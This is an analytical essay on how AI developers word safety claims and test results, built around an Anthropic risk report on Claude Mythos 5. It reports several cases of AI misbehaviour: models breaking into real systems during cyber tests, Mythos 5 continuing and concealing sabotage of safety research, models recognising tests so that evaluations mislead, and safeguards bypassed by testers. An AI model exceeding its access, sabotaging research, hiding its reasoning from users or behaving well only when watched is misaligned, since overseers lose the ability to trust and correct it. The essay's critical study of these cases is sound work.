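Anthropic numbered the claims in its August 2026 risk report. The argument about misalignment has eight, up from four in February, and some have sub-claims. Claim 3, "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely," covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a model that Anthropic uses internally and, as Axios reported, does not plan to release.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that either model has a seriously dangerous tendency that affects its behavior in many kinds of situations ("pervasive") and that the company has missed ("unknown").

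The table restates the four sub-claims. The first three columns paraphrase Anthropic's arguments, and the last column lists what a critic could look for.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it or badly weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Earlier Anthropic models did not seem to have this problem, so these two probably don't either | Anthropic has not found it in earlier, less capable models | Similar training produces similar behavior, and Anthropic would have noticed the problem | Someone finds it in an earlier model, or shows that it appears only in more capable ones |
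| 3.2 Models that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to spot, so an accidental case is somewhat unlikely to have escaped notice | Experiments with those models | Accidental misalignment would be no more severe and no better hidden | Ordinary training produces a model with a subtle but widespread problem |
| 3.3 The training of these two models is somewhat unlikely to have caused a problem that Anthropic missed | How the models behaved during training | A model that was going to misbehave in use would have shown signs of it in training | A model behaves well all through training and badly afterward |
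| 3.4 Anthropic's tests for misalignment would probably have exposed the problem, and they did not | The results of those tests | The models did not recognize the tests and hide their tendencies, and had not simply learned to pass | The same tests miss a misaligned model that researchers have planted |

Anthropic itself said it had become less confident in step 3.2 after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

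The warrant for 3.4 is that these tests would find the problem if it existed. Anthropic made the same argument about Mythos Preview in April, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, discusses it as "reliability of the assessment." Naming this step separately lets a critic accept every test result and still dispute Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic calls the problem "unlikely" in sections 3.1 and 3.4 and only "somewhat unlikely" in 3.2 and 3.3, but concludes overall that it is "very unlikely." This conclusion is stronger than that of any single section. That can be reasonable, because four arguments together can be more convincing than one, but only if they don't all rest on the same mistake.

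Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a critic starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has the problem. Suppose also that each of the four reasons would always look reassuring for a sound model, and would look reassuring half the time for a misaligned one. If the four are independent, a misaligned model gets through all of them one time in 16, and the critic's estimate should fall to

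(0.1 × 1/16) ÷ (0.1 × 1/16 + 0.9) = 0.007, or 0.7%.

If a single skill at hiding would defeat all four at once, the model gets through half the time. The estimate then falls only to

(0.1 × 1/2) ÷ (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9) = 0.053, or about 5%.

At least two of Anthropic's four reasons for Claim 3 depend on Claim 1 in the same chapter, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Sub-claim 3.1 depends on this because a model that could hide its tendencies might have done so in earlier versions too. Sub-claim 3.4 would also be weaker if Claim 1 were false. A critic of Claim 3 who has limited time should probably examine Claim 1 instead.

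The numbering also helps readers spot smaller problems. The heading of 3.3 leaves out the word "severe," so taken literally it covers more than the other three headings. This may be a slip, but a reader can cite the section and ask whether the omission was intended.

### Publishing objections beside the claim

Each entry in the table's last column is a possible defeater. In a 2015 report for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein distinguish three kinds. For 3.4, a rebutting defeater would be direct evidence that Mythos 5 is misaligned. An undermining defeater would show that the evidence is faulty, for example because of a bug in the software that scored the tests. An undercutting defeater would show that the results, even if accurate, don't support the conclusion, for example because the model knew it was being tested.

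Outsiders seldom have rebutting evidence, because they would need to run their own experiments on the model to get it. But a teacher or a detective who knows how people behave when they think someone is watching could raise an undercutting objection to 3.4. To do so, they need to see the warrant.

Anthropic publishes a good deal that counts against its own argument. The August report has a section on limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and it also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. But a reader who wants to find everything that counts against sub-claim 3.4 has to look in several parts of the report. Anthropic discusses test recognition under the sub-claim, which begins on page 45, but lists it as a limitation on page 68, and Claude's review starts on page 72.

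It would be better to put each serious objection directly under the claim it threatens, followed by the developer's answer and what remains doubtful. Incidents that Anthropic disclosed after July 15, the date the report covers, can serve as an example. An entry under 3.1 might read as follows.

- Objection: In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. If Anthropic overlooked this, it could have overlooked a more general problem in its earlier models.
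- Answer: According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic calls their actions misaligned but narrow, since they kept to the exercise and never tried to hide what they did. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.
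- Still doubtful: The company's first search missed a set of transcripts, so an incident from January came to light only in August. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked. As of September, Anthropic had not assessed a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its own tests of Mythos 5.
- Effect on the claim: The incidents do not refute Claim 3, because the misbehavior was not pervasive. They weaken the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed a problem in earlier models, though a tendency that showed up everywhere would be harder to miss than four test runs.

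The entry for each objection should carry a date and a number, and the developer should keep it in place after answering it, so that readers can judge the answer. Goodenough and his colleagues also suggest reporting how many of the known objections, which they call defeaters, the author has eliminated, for example eight out of ten. This is risky in a public document because the developer chooses which objections to list, and could reach 18 out of 20 by adding ten easy ones. Listing the unanswered objections first would be more informative.

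### Checking whether the wording informs

Kaas and Habli propose judging safety communication by the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who described what people expect of each other in a cooperative conversation. As questions for an editor, they might be:

- Quantity: Does this give readers as much as they need, and no more?
- Quality: Does the writer believe it and have evidence for it?
- Relation: Does it bear on the claim?
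- Manner: Is it clear, brief and in a sensible order?

The headings under Claim 3 do badly on manner because few people outside the field would guess that "adversarially-designed training processes" refers to experiments in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave. The heading of Claim 3 also gives too little information to meet the test of quantity, since it omits which models the claim covers and as of what date. Specialists can find both elsewhere in the report, but a journalist who quotes only the heading will leave them out. The question about relation would catch the common practice of padding an argument with tests unrelated to the danger under discussion.

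Grice's work also helps explain how a true sentence can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is being cooperative, so they infer more than the speaker literally says. When a company writes "our tests found no dangerous goals," most people will suppose that the tests could have found them, because otherwise there would be little point in mentioning the result. Readers then accept the warrant even though the company never stated it. A more honest version is, "Our tests found no dangerous goals. We think they would have, because they caught most of the faulty models we planted." A developer that can't truthfully give such a reason should say so.

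The maxims describe people who are trying to inform each other, but a company also wants to reassure its customers and investors. So someone outside the team that wrote the document should apply the maxims to it, and the developer still needs to test the wording on readers.

### Objections to safety cases and plain versions

Specialists may object that plain language removes the conditions that make a claim true, and this could happen to Claim 3. A headline writer might shorten it to "Anthropic says dangerous AI behavior is very unlikely." Without "unknown," the sentence seems to deny problems that Anthropic has already reported. Without "pervasive," it covers tendencies that appear only in particular situations, for which Anthropic instead claims that the expected harm is low.

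But technical versions simplify too. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of felicitous falsehoods, which are simplifications that are true enough for their purpose, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They want whoever writes a safety case to search for these and argue that each one is acceptable for the decision. Someone writing a plain version could do the same by listing every condition it leaves out and asking whether the omission could make a reader believe something false or decide differently. The writer would have to keep "unknown" and "pervasive", in ordinary words, but could move the exact date to the next sentence.

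Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, warned in a 2011 paper on safety cases that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence in its favor. She would rather they look for ways the system could be unsafe. This confirmation bias is a danger at an AI company, where the people writing the argument often want to release the model.

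Writing down defeaters pushes authors to do some of what Leveson wants, and the general idea has experimental support. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to assess studies of it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased had little effect, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite made their judgments noticeably less biased. The participants were students with no commercial stake in the answer, so the effect may be smaller among people whose company is waiting to launch a product. Developers should at least write down what would refute a claim before they run the tests, and pay someone who had no part in making the argument to challenge it.

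Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired. But they agree with part of the criticism, because they think researchers on AI safety cases mostly argue that a system is safe to release because tests of the finished product found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout the design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument for their safety.

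Claim 3 only partly meets that standard. Sub-claim 3.3 concerns how Anthropic trained the models, but the argument still depends heavily on the company having looked for a problem and not found one. It may be hard to do better at present, because AI developers know much less about why a training run produces a particular tendency than engineers know about why a turbine blade will hold. A developer in this position should say openly that its case rests mainly on tests, because readers may otherwise assume that it understands its models as well as engineers understand aircraft engines.

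The best-known failure of a safety case also comes from aviation. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for decades. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but had presented the task as complete.

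Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have them be short, easy to understand and written by the people who used the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. The name did not catch on, and Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

Officials would have found it hard to sign off the Nimrod documents if a summary on the first page had shown that most of the hazards were still open or unclassified. An AI developer can provide a similar summary with little effort by putting the number of unanswered objections, and the most serious of them, next to its conclusion.

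People may not understand even a short document, and AI may make this problem worse. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent even when nobody really understands the argument. They propose that whoever approves a release should state in writing that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, and why the decision was framed that way. For each, the person would have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

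The researchers applied this on paper to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They devised tests for each kind of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether they would expose an executive who had only skimmed the document. A company could try the tests on its own directors. For Claim 3, it might ask them how much less confident they would be in the conclusion if they learned that the models could usually detect when they were being tested.

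## Stating test results, probabilities and uncertainty

To answer that question, a director would first have to work out how sure Anthropic was when it wrote "very unlikely," because the heading of Claim 3 has no number. Researchers in other fields have measured what happens when readers have to supply the number themselves.

### Words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" in its reports as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed 223 people sentences from one of the reports and asked what probabilities the IPCC had in mind. The answers matched the definitions poorly, and giving people the table of definitions helped only slightly. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*,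 which the European Food Safety Authority wrote for its own scientists, reviews this and similar experiments. Readers' interpretations of different words overlapped, and their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they thought an event it called very unlikely was more probable than it meant.

Readers understand a probability word better when its numerical range is printed next to it. Budescu and colleagues found in 2014, with samples from 24 countries, that this brought readers closer to the official meaning. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the scale that American intelligence agencies use on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time without help, and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)." Showing the range only when readers clicked on the word or hovered over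 it helped little.

Using an official scale of probability words without printing it would not help readers, because the scales differ. "Very unlikely" means at most 10% to the IPCC but can mean 20% to an American intelligence analyst. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, and "likely" starts at 60% on NATO's and at 66% on the other two.

People also interpret probability words differently depending on the event. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less when the subject was an avalanche. This may be because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche counts as high. Writers might similarly disagree about whether a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe is "low" or intolerably high.

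### "Very low but not negligible"

In its pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible." It used nearly the same phrase in February 2026 for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that assessment and agreed with the rating, although it thought the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results and some misbehavior might have gone unnoticed. It is hard to know how closely the two agreed, because Anthropic could have meant one chance in 10,000 and METR one in 50.

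"Negligible" is a value judgment, as is "acceptably safe" in a safety case. The Cumbrian farmers had reason to judge the fallout differently from the officials who called it negligible.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. According to The Next Web, the new rating reflected greater uncertainty, and Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low." Because the company used one word for both the size of the risk and its confidence in the estimate, many readers probably assumed that it now thought its models more dangerous. The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, and a developer could do the same in plain language: "Our best estimate has not changed, but we trust it less than we did in February." Anthropic came closer to this elsewhere in the August report. According to Axios, it said it was less confident in its assessment of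 Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what the models could do.

None of the three official scales includes "somewhat unlikely," which Anthropic uses often. In the June system card, for example, Anthropic finds it "somewhat unlikely" that the odd situations in which Mythos 5 might undermine research would also be the ones where it could do the most damage. One reader could take this to mean 20% and another 45%.

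Such differences grow when an argument combines several phrases. In the August report, Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely," and Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes Claim 6 but adds, in fairness to Anthropic, that "somewhat likely" is not that likely. Suppose a trusting reader takes the two phrases as 1% and 80%, and a skeptical one takes them as 10% and 55%. The chance that the problem exists and that nothing would stop its harm is then

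0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, for the trusting reader, and

0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045, or about 1 in 22, for the skeptical one.

Neither has misread the text, but one of them thinks the danger is more than 20 times as great.

Developers can give a wide range if they have no way to calculate such numbers and worry that printing them would suggest a precision they don't have. For example, a company could write "very unlikely (in our judgment, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50)" and say that the range comes from staff opinion and not from counting failures. Critics would then have something definite to dispute. If the staff can't agree on any range, the company should say so, because readers will otherwise assume that the words are based on an estimate.

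### Numbers readers can use

Some of the best evidence on whether to state probabilities in words or numbers comes from drug leaflets. In 2004 Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry asked 120 heart patients about the side effects of a cholesterol drug. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their own chance of getting it at 34% on average, while those who read "2.5%" put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, the average estimate was 18% among patients who read "rare" and 2% among those who read "0.04%". Patients given the figures still overestimated the risk, but by much less. *Words or numbers?*, a review of ten randomized trials of such leaflets, also supports using numbers.

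Test results are also easier to interpret when they are given as what the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies, which are simple counts from one group. In an invented example, one chatbot conversation in 1,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and monitoring software flags 90% of these attempts and 1% of harmless conversations. Of 10,000 conversations, 10 are misuse, and the software flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the other 9,990. So only 9 of the 109 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are misuse. Given only the percentages, many people would say about 90%.

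In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students problems like this. The students solved 16% of them with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Three years later, 48 doctors solved 10% of medical versions with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 papers and found a smaller average gain, from about 4% to 24%. Since about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies, the writer should do the arithmetic and print the result.

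A comparison can also mislead people if it leaves out the starting figure. In 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

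The doubling is a relative risk, and the two counts are absolute risks. A 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues found that people understood relative and absolute reductions in risk about equally well, but the relative version persuaded them more, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. So a writer can make a result more persuasive by choosing the relative format, without making it easier to understand. For example, the June card says that in a simulated business, Fable 5 tried to fix prices at more than double the rate of Claude Opus 4.8, even after allowing for how many emails it sent, but the card doesn't give either rate.

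An absolute risk is most useful when stated on the scale of the reader's own life. OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 means little to most people. Someone who sends 20 messages a day gets 7,300 replies a year, so if their conversations were typical, they could expect about two harassing replies every three years.

### Drug facts boxes

In the late 1990s and 2000s the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms. Its main part compares outcomes for people who took the drug with outcomes for people who took a placebo or another drug. In 2009 they and Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials of the box with American adults. All participants saw real magazine advertisements, one group with the usual page of small print and the other with a facts box in its place.

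In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs. In the box group, 70% correctly identified the more effective one, compared with 8% in the small-print group. When asked which they would take if both were free, 68% of the box group and 31% of the small-print group chose the better drug. The second trial, with 219 people, included a drug for preventing heart attacks. In the box group, 72% correctly stated how much the drug reduced the risk, compared with 9% in the small-print group, where 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

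These effects are very large, partly because the small print was so bad. Good reporting also makes it harder to hide a poor product. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that in the two main trials combined, the drug did no better than a placebo on memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and gives the rates of brain swelling and bleeding.

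The comparison column shows how much of the harm the drug causes, which a list of side effects does not. Researchers looked for studies on whether readers of package leaflets could work this out, and by 2018 had found none. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports the randomized survey they then ran, in which facts boxes were among the formats that helped readers do so.

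A developer writing about biological weapons should likewise report how far people got with the model beside how far a similar group got with a search engine. For a model's own misbehavior, the natural comparison is the previous model. A drug trial counts heart attacks in real patients, but most AI safety tests count behavior in situations that the testers made up, so a box for an AI model also needs a line describing those situations.

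### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers may worry that giving a range makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 BBC News website readers.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with an estimate in it, for instance that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only that figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower." The researchers then asked for ratings and averaged them:

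| Text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal hedge | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the uncertainty in the range, but their trust fell so little that the drop could be chance. The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by three-quarters of a standard deviation and trust in the writers by about a quarter. A second experiment found the same pattern for the number, but the hedge had no clear effect on trust in the writers. People's prior views on the topics, which included climate change, did not alter how they reacted to the uncertainty.

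In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. Saying the number was uncertain without saying by how much could lower trust in both.

The verbal hedge in these experiments told readers less than the numerical range did, since "somewhat higher or lower" could mean a thousand people or half a million. Readers could reasonably trust a number less for that reason, so the experiments don't show that readers punish honesty in words or reward it in numbers. Readers also don't necessarily take in the size of a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers found the number no more or less uncertain. The writer has to say what the width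 means, for example, "This range is too wide to tell whether the new model is safer than the old one."

Averages also hide disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic on government estimates of environmental risks. Across their studies, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Environmental risk estimates may be a better comparison for an AI company's risk estimates than unemployment figures are. A company estimating the danger of its own product has a reason to bias the number, and some readers will suspect that a wide range is an excuse. Explaining where the range comes from should help more than narrowing it.

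### Informing or persuading

In a 2020 *Nature* article, three of the researchers who ran the trust experiments, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter, set out five rules for communicating evidence with the journalist Michael Blastland and the health psychologist Theresa Marteau. The rules are for experts to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and warn people in advance about misinformation.

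The first rule is controversial in public health, where persuasion may save lives. In an epidemic, a leaflet that dwells on every uncertainty could put some people off vaccination, and some of them could die. People who think AI could kill everyone might argue that warnings should persuade too, and a developer might argue for talking the public out of fears it considers groundless. But a developer's risk report has readers who face different decisions, and the developer earns money if they feel reassured, so the first rule seems right for developers.

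It is also the hardest of the five to enforce, because writers can persuade with true numbers. Artyom Sedrakyan and Chuck Shih examined papers in three leading medical journals and found that about a third gave benefits and harms in different formats, usually so that the benefits looked larger. An editor at an AI company can check whether improvements appear as "five times safer" while setbacks appear as "a rise of 0.4 percentage points." A developer is less likely to mix formats this way, deliberately or by accident, if it chooses them before the results come in.

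The fourth rule would change risk reports the most. A reader who sees that a model passed five tests also needs to know who ran each test and how thorough it was. For example, one may have been a large experiment by outsiders and the other four quick checks by the team that built the model.

### No failures in 300 tests

Developers often report that a model never did something harmful in testing. Suppose that a company runs 300 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

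(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> = 0.0099, or about 1%.

A well-known shortcut, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* when *n* tests produce no failures. For the company's 300 tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The results are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

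One failure in the 300 would raise the bound only to about 1.6%. A perfect score and a single failure are therefore similar evidence about the true rate, though they probably seem quite different to most readers.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent of one another and a random sample of real uses, that the scorers notice every failure, and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. AI tests often break all of these assumptions.

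The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the company wrote 30 situations and ran ten slightly different versions of each, it may in effect have run only 30 tests, and the bound is then about 10%. The sample is also seldom random, because testers write prompts about whatever worries them, so the bound can be too high or too low. Anthropic's largest audit of Mythos 5 consisted mostly of unusual and tempting situations, and Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

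People who attack a system on purpose try one approach after another until something works, then repeat it, rather than sampling at random. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed only a few hours to find a method that got past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions about cyberattacks. A failure rate on ordinary prompts is almost no help in predicting whether such attacks will succeed. Reporting how much effort an attack takes is more informative. Anthropic partly does this when it says it expects those safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

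The most serious problem is that a model may recognize a test. Running more tests doesn't correct for this, because a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking will pass any number of tests it recognizes. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which several Claude models worked as research assistants. None of the models started to sabotage the research. If each scenario counted as one independent test, the rule of three (3 divided by the number of tests) would put the upper bound on the sabotage rate at about 1%. But all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and UK AISI advises interpreting the results cautiously.

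For the invented example, a public document might say, "The model passed all 300 of our tests. Even if real use were just like the tests, the model could still fail as often as 1 time in 100. Real use will differ, because people will try to make the model fail and because the model may have detected that we were testing it."

### Seven times more likely

In June 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in the same way, and Anthropic included the results in the system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research center Simula, reports that the tests found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also criticized where the card put this result, but didn't give the rates behind the ratio.

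UK AISI gave each model a record of work in which an AI had already begun to compromise a piece of safety research, and let the model continue as if the work were its own. According to the card, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 started from scratch, it never compromised the research.

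All of the following statements are therefore true. The second column contains guesses, which a developer would need to test on readers.

| Statement | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 was seven times likelier than Mythos Preview to carry on with sabotage | It does this most of the time |
| Mythos 5 was 14 times likelier than Opus 4.8 to carry on | It is twice as bad as the first statement suggests |
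| The rate rose by 12 percentage points | There was a moderate change from an unknown starting point |
| Mythos 5 did not carry on 86% of the time | It did well, unless the reader knows that Mythos Preview managed 98% |
| Mythos 5 never began sabotage unprompted | There is nothing to worry about |

The ratio is also less certain than it looks because its denominator is very small. A rate reported as 2% could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, so rounding alone could put the ratio between about 5 and 10. In the earlier version of the test, which used pre-release copies of the models, UK AISI measured 7% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Opus 4.7. The 14% rate is double the first figure, and its ratio to the second can't be calculated. The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, which is why UK AISI reran the older models before comparing them with Mythos 5. UK AISI's summary in the card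 omits the number of runs behind each percentage, so readers can't work out the margin of error.

The absolute rate can mislead too. The 14% applies only to work that testers had already sabotaged, so a headline saying "Claude sabotages 14% of safety research" would be false. For that reason, Anthropic doesn't consider the result a sign of active danger. UK AISI isn't sure what the result implies for real use but calls the increase "noteworthy," partly because a model that drifts into misbehavior might then persist in it.

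Another pair of percentages in the card shows why counts help. UK AISI looked at runs where the model continued the sabotage and its private reasoning was recorded, and checked whether what the model told users matched that reasoning. It found a mismatch 69% of the time for Mythos 5 and 68% for Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 continued the sabotage far more often. If those percentages held for all runs where the model continued the sabotage, about 10 in every 100 runs would end in hidden sabotage with Mythos 5, and about 1 in 100 with Mythos Preview.

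A version of the drug facts box could present the main results together, with the improvement and the setback in the same units:

| Out of 100 runs or comparisons | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly refused to help with safety research (lower is better) | 7 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Carried on with sabotage already under way (lower is better) | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
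| Told real work from an imitation when asked (guessing would score 50) | 84 | 72 | 78 | 60 |

Below it, the developer could add: "UK AISI invented these situations, and we do not know how often similar ones arise in real use. Mythos 5 never started sabotage on its own in these tests. But it was the best of the four models at telling real work from an imitation, so its good results are weaker evidence than the same results from an older model."

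## Reporting an evaluation so that others can check it

A researcher could not repeat UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 from the percentages alone. Testers make many choices before testing begins, and some of these can change the score more than switching to a newer model does.

### What a checker needs

The examples in this table come from an invented test in which a model answers 200 questions about why laboratory experiments failed.

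| What to report | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The version of May 3, released unchanged on May 20 | Companies often go on training a model after testing it |
| Prompts | The full instructions and one sample question | A model may do better when told to work step by step |
| Tools | Web search, but no way to run code | A model with a search engine can look up what it doesn't know |
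| Number of attempts | One per question | More attempts produce more successes |
| Scoring rule | The model must pick every correct option, with no partial credit | Partial credit raises the score |
| Human baseline | Twelve virologists averaged 40% | Without it, few readers can tell whether 45% is alarming |
| Safeguards | Off | If refusals count as wrong answers, a capable model looks ignorant |
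| Result that would have triggered action | 50% or more | Otherwise the company can decide what counts as high after seeing the score |

The number of attempts can make an enormous difference. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten. If testers give it ten independent attempts and count any success, its score rises from 10% to

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65, or 65%.

Both figures are correct. The 10% applies to someone who acts on the first answer, and the 65% to someone who can try all ten and see which one works.

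The scoring rule also determines how well a model can do by guessing. With four options and one right answer, guessing scores 25%. If one or more of the four could be right and the model has to pick exactly the right set, there are 15 possible answers, and guessing scores about 7%.

### The STREAM standard

The most detailed public checklist for this is STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting people in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. It includes most of the items in the table above, as well as some that a journalist could use without knowing any biology, such as how long the team had to interpret the results before release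 and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what they meant.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all worked on STREAM, then used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to compare reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. In OpenAI's report on o3, one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. The best-reported test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

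Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the same as the older o1. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, the organization behind the test, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to show the improvement. OpenAI said which format it had used but not how that might affect the scores, although it clearly explained a similar change to another test.

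Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Even this comparison needs care, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

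Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, which matters a good deal in judging how dangerous the model is. One sample question, with the pathogen's name removed, would have helped.

None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion. The last is the hardest to supply. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but readers also needed to know how many tests, and which ones, a model would have to fail before the company changed its conclusion. Companies may reasonably reply that they judge all the evidence together and can't reduce that judgment to a formula. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish a set of results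 that would indicate a higher risk, and remain free to revise it. A company that later departs from the set has to explain why, which helps critics even though the set isn't binding.

The comparison covers three documents from one season, and the researchers say others could reasonably score them differently. Only one researcher assessed the Gemini report before the group discussed it, though all three companies had a chance to object to the findings. Practice has since changed on at least two points. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life sciences research, lists a virology test in which the model must select several answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the threshold they inform and puts tests that are only for information under a separate heading, so critics can see which results to challenge first.

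### Who ran the test

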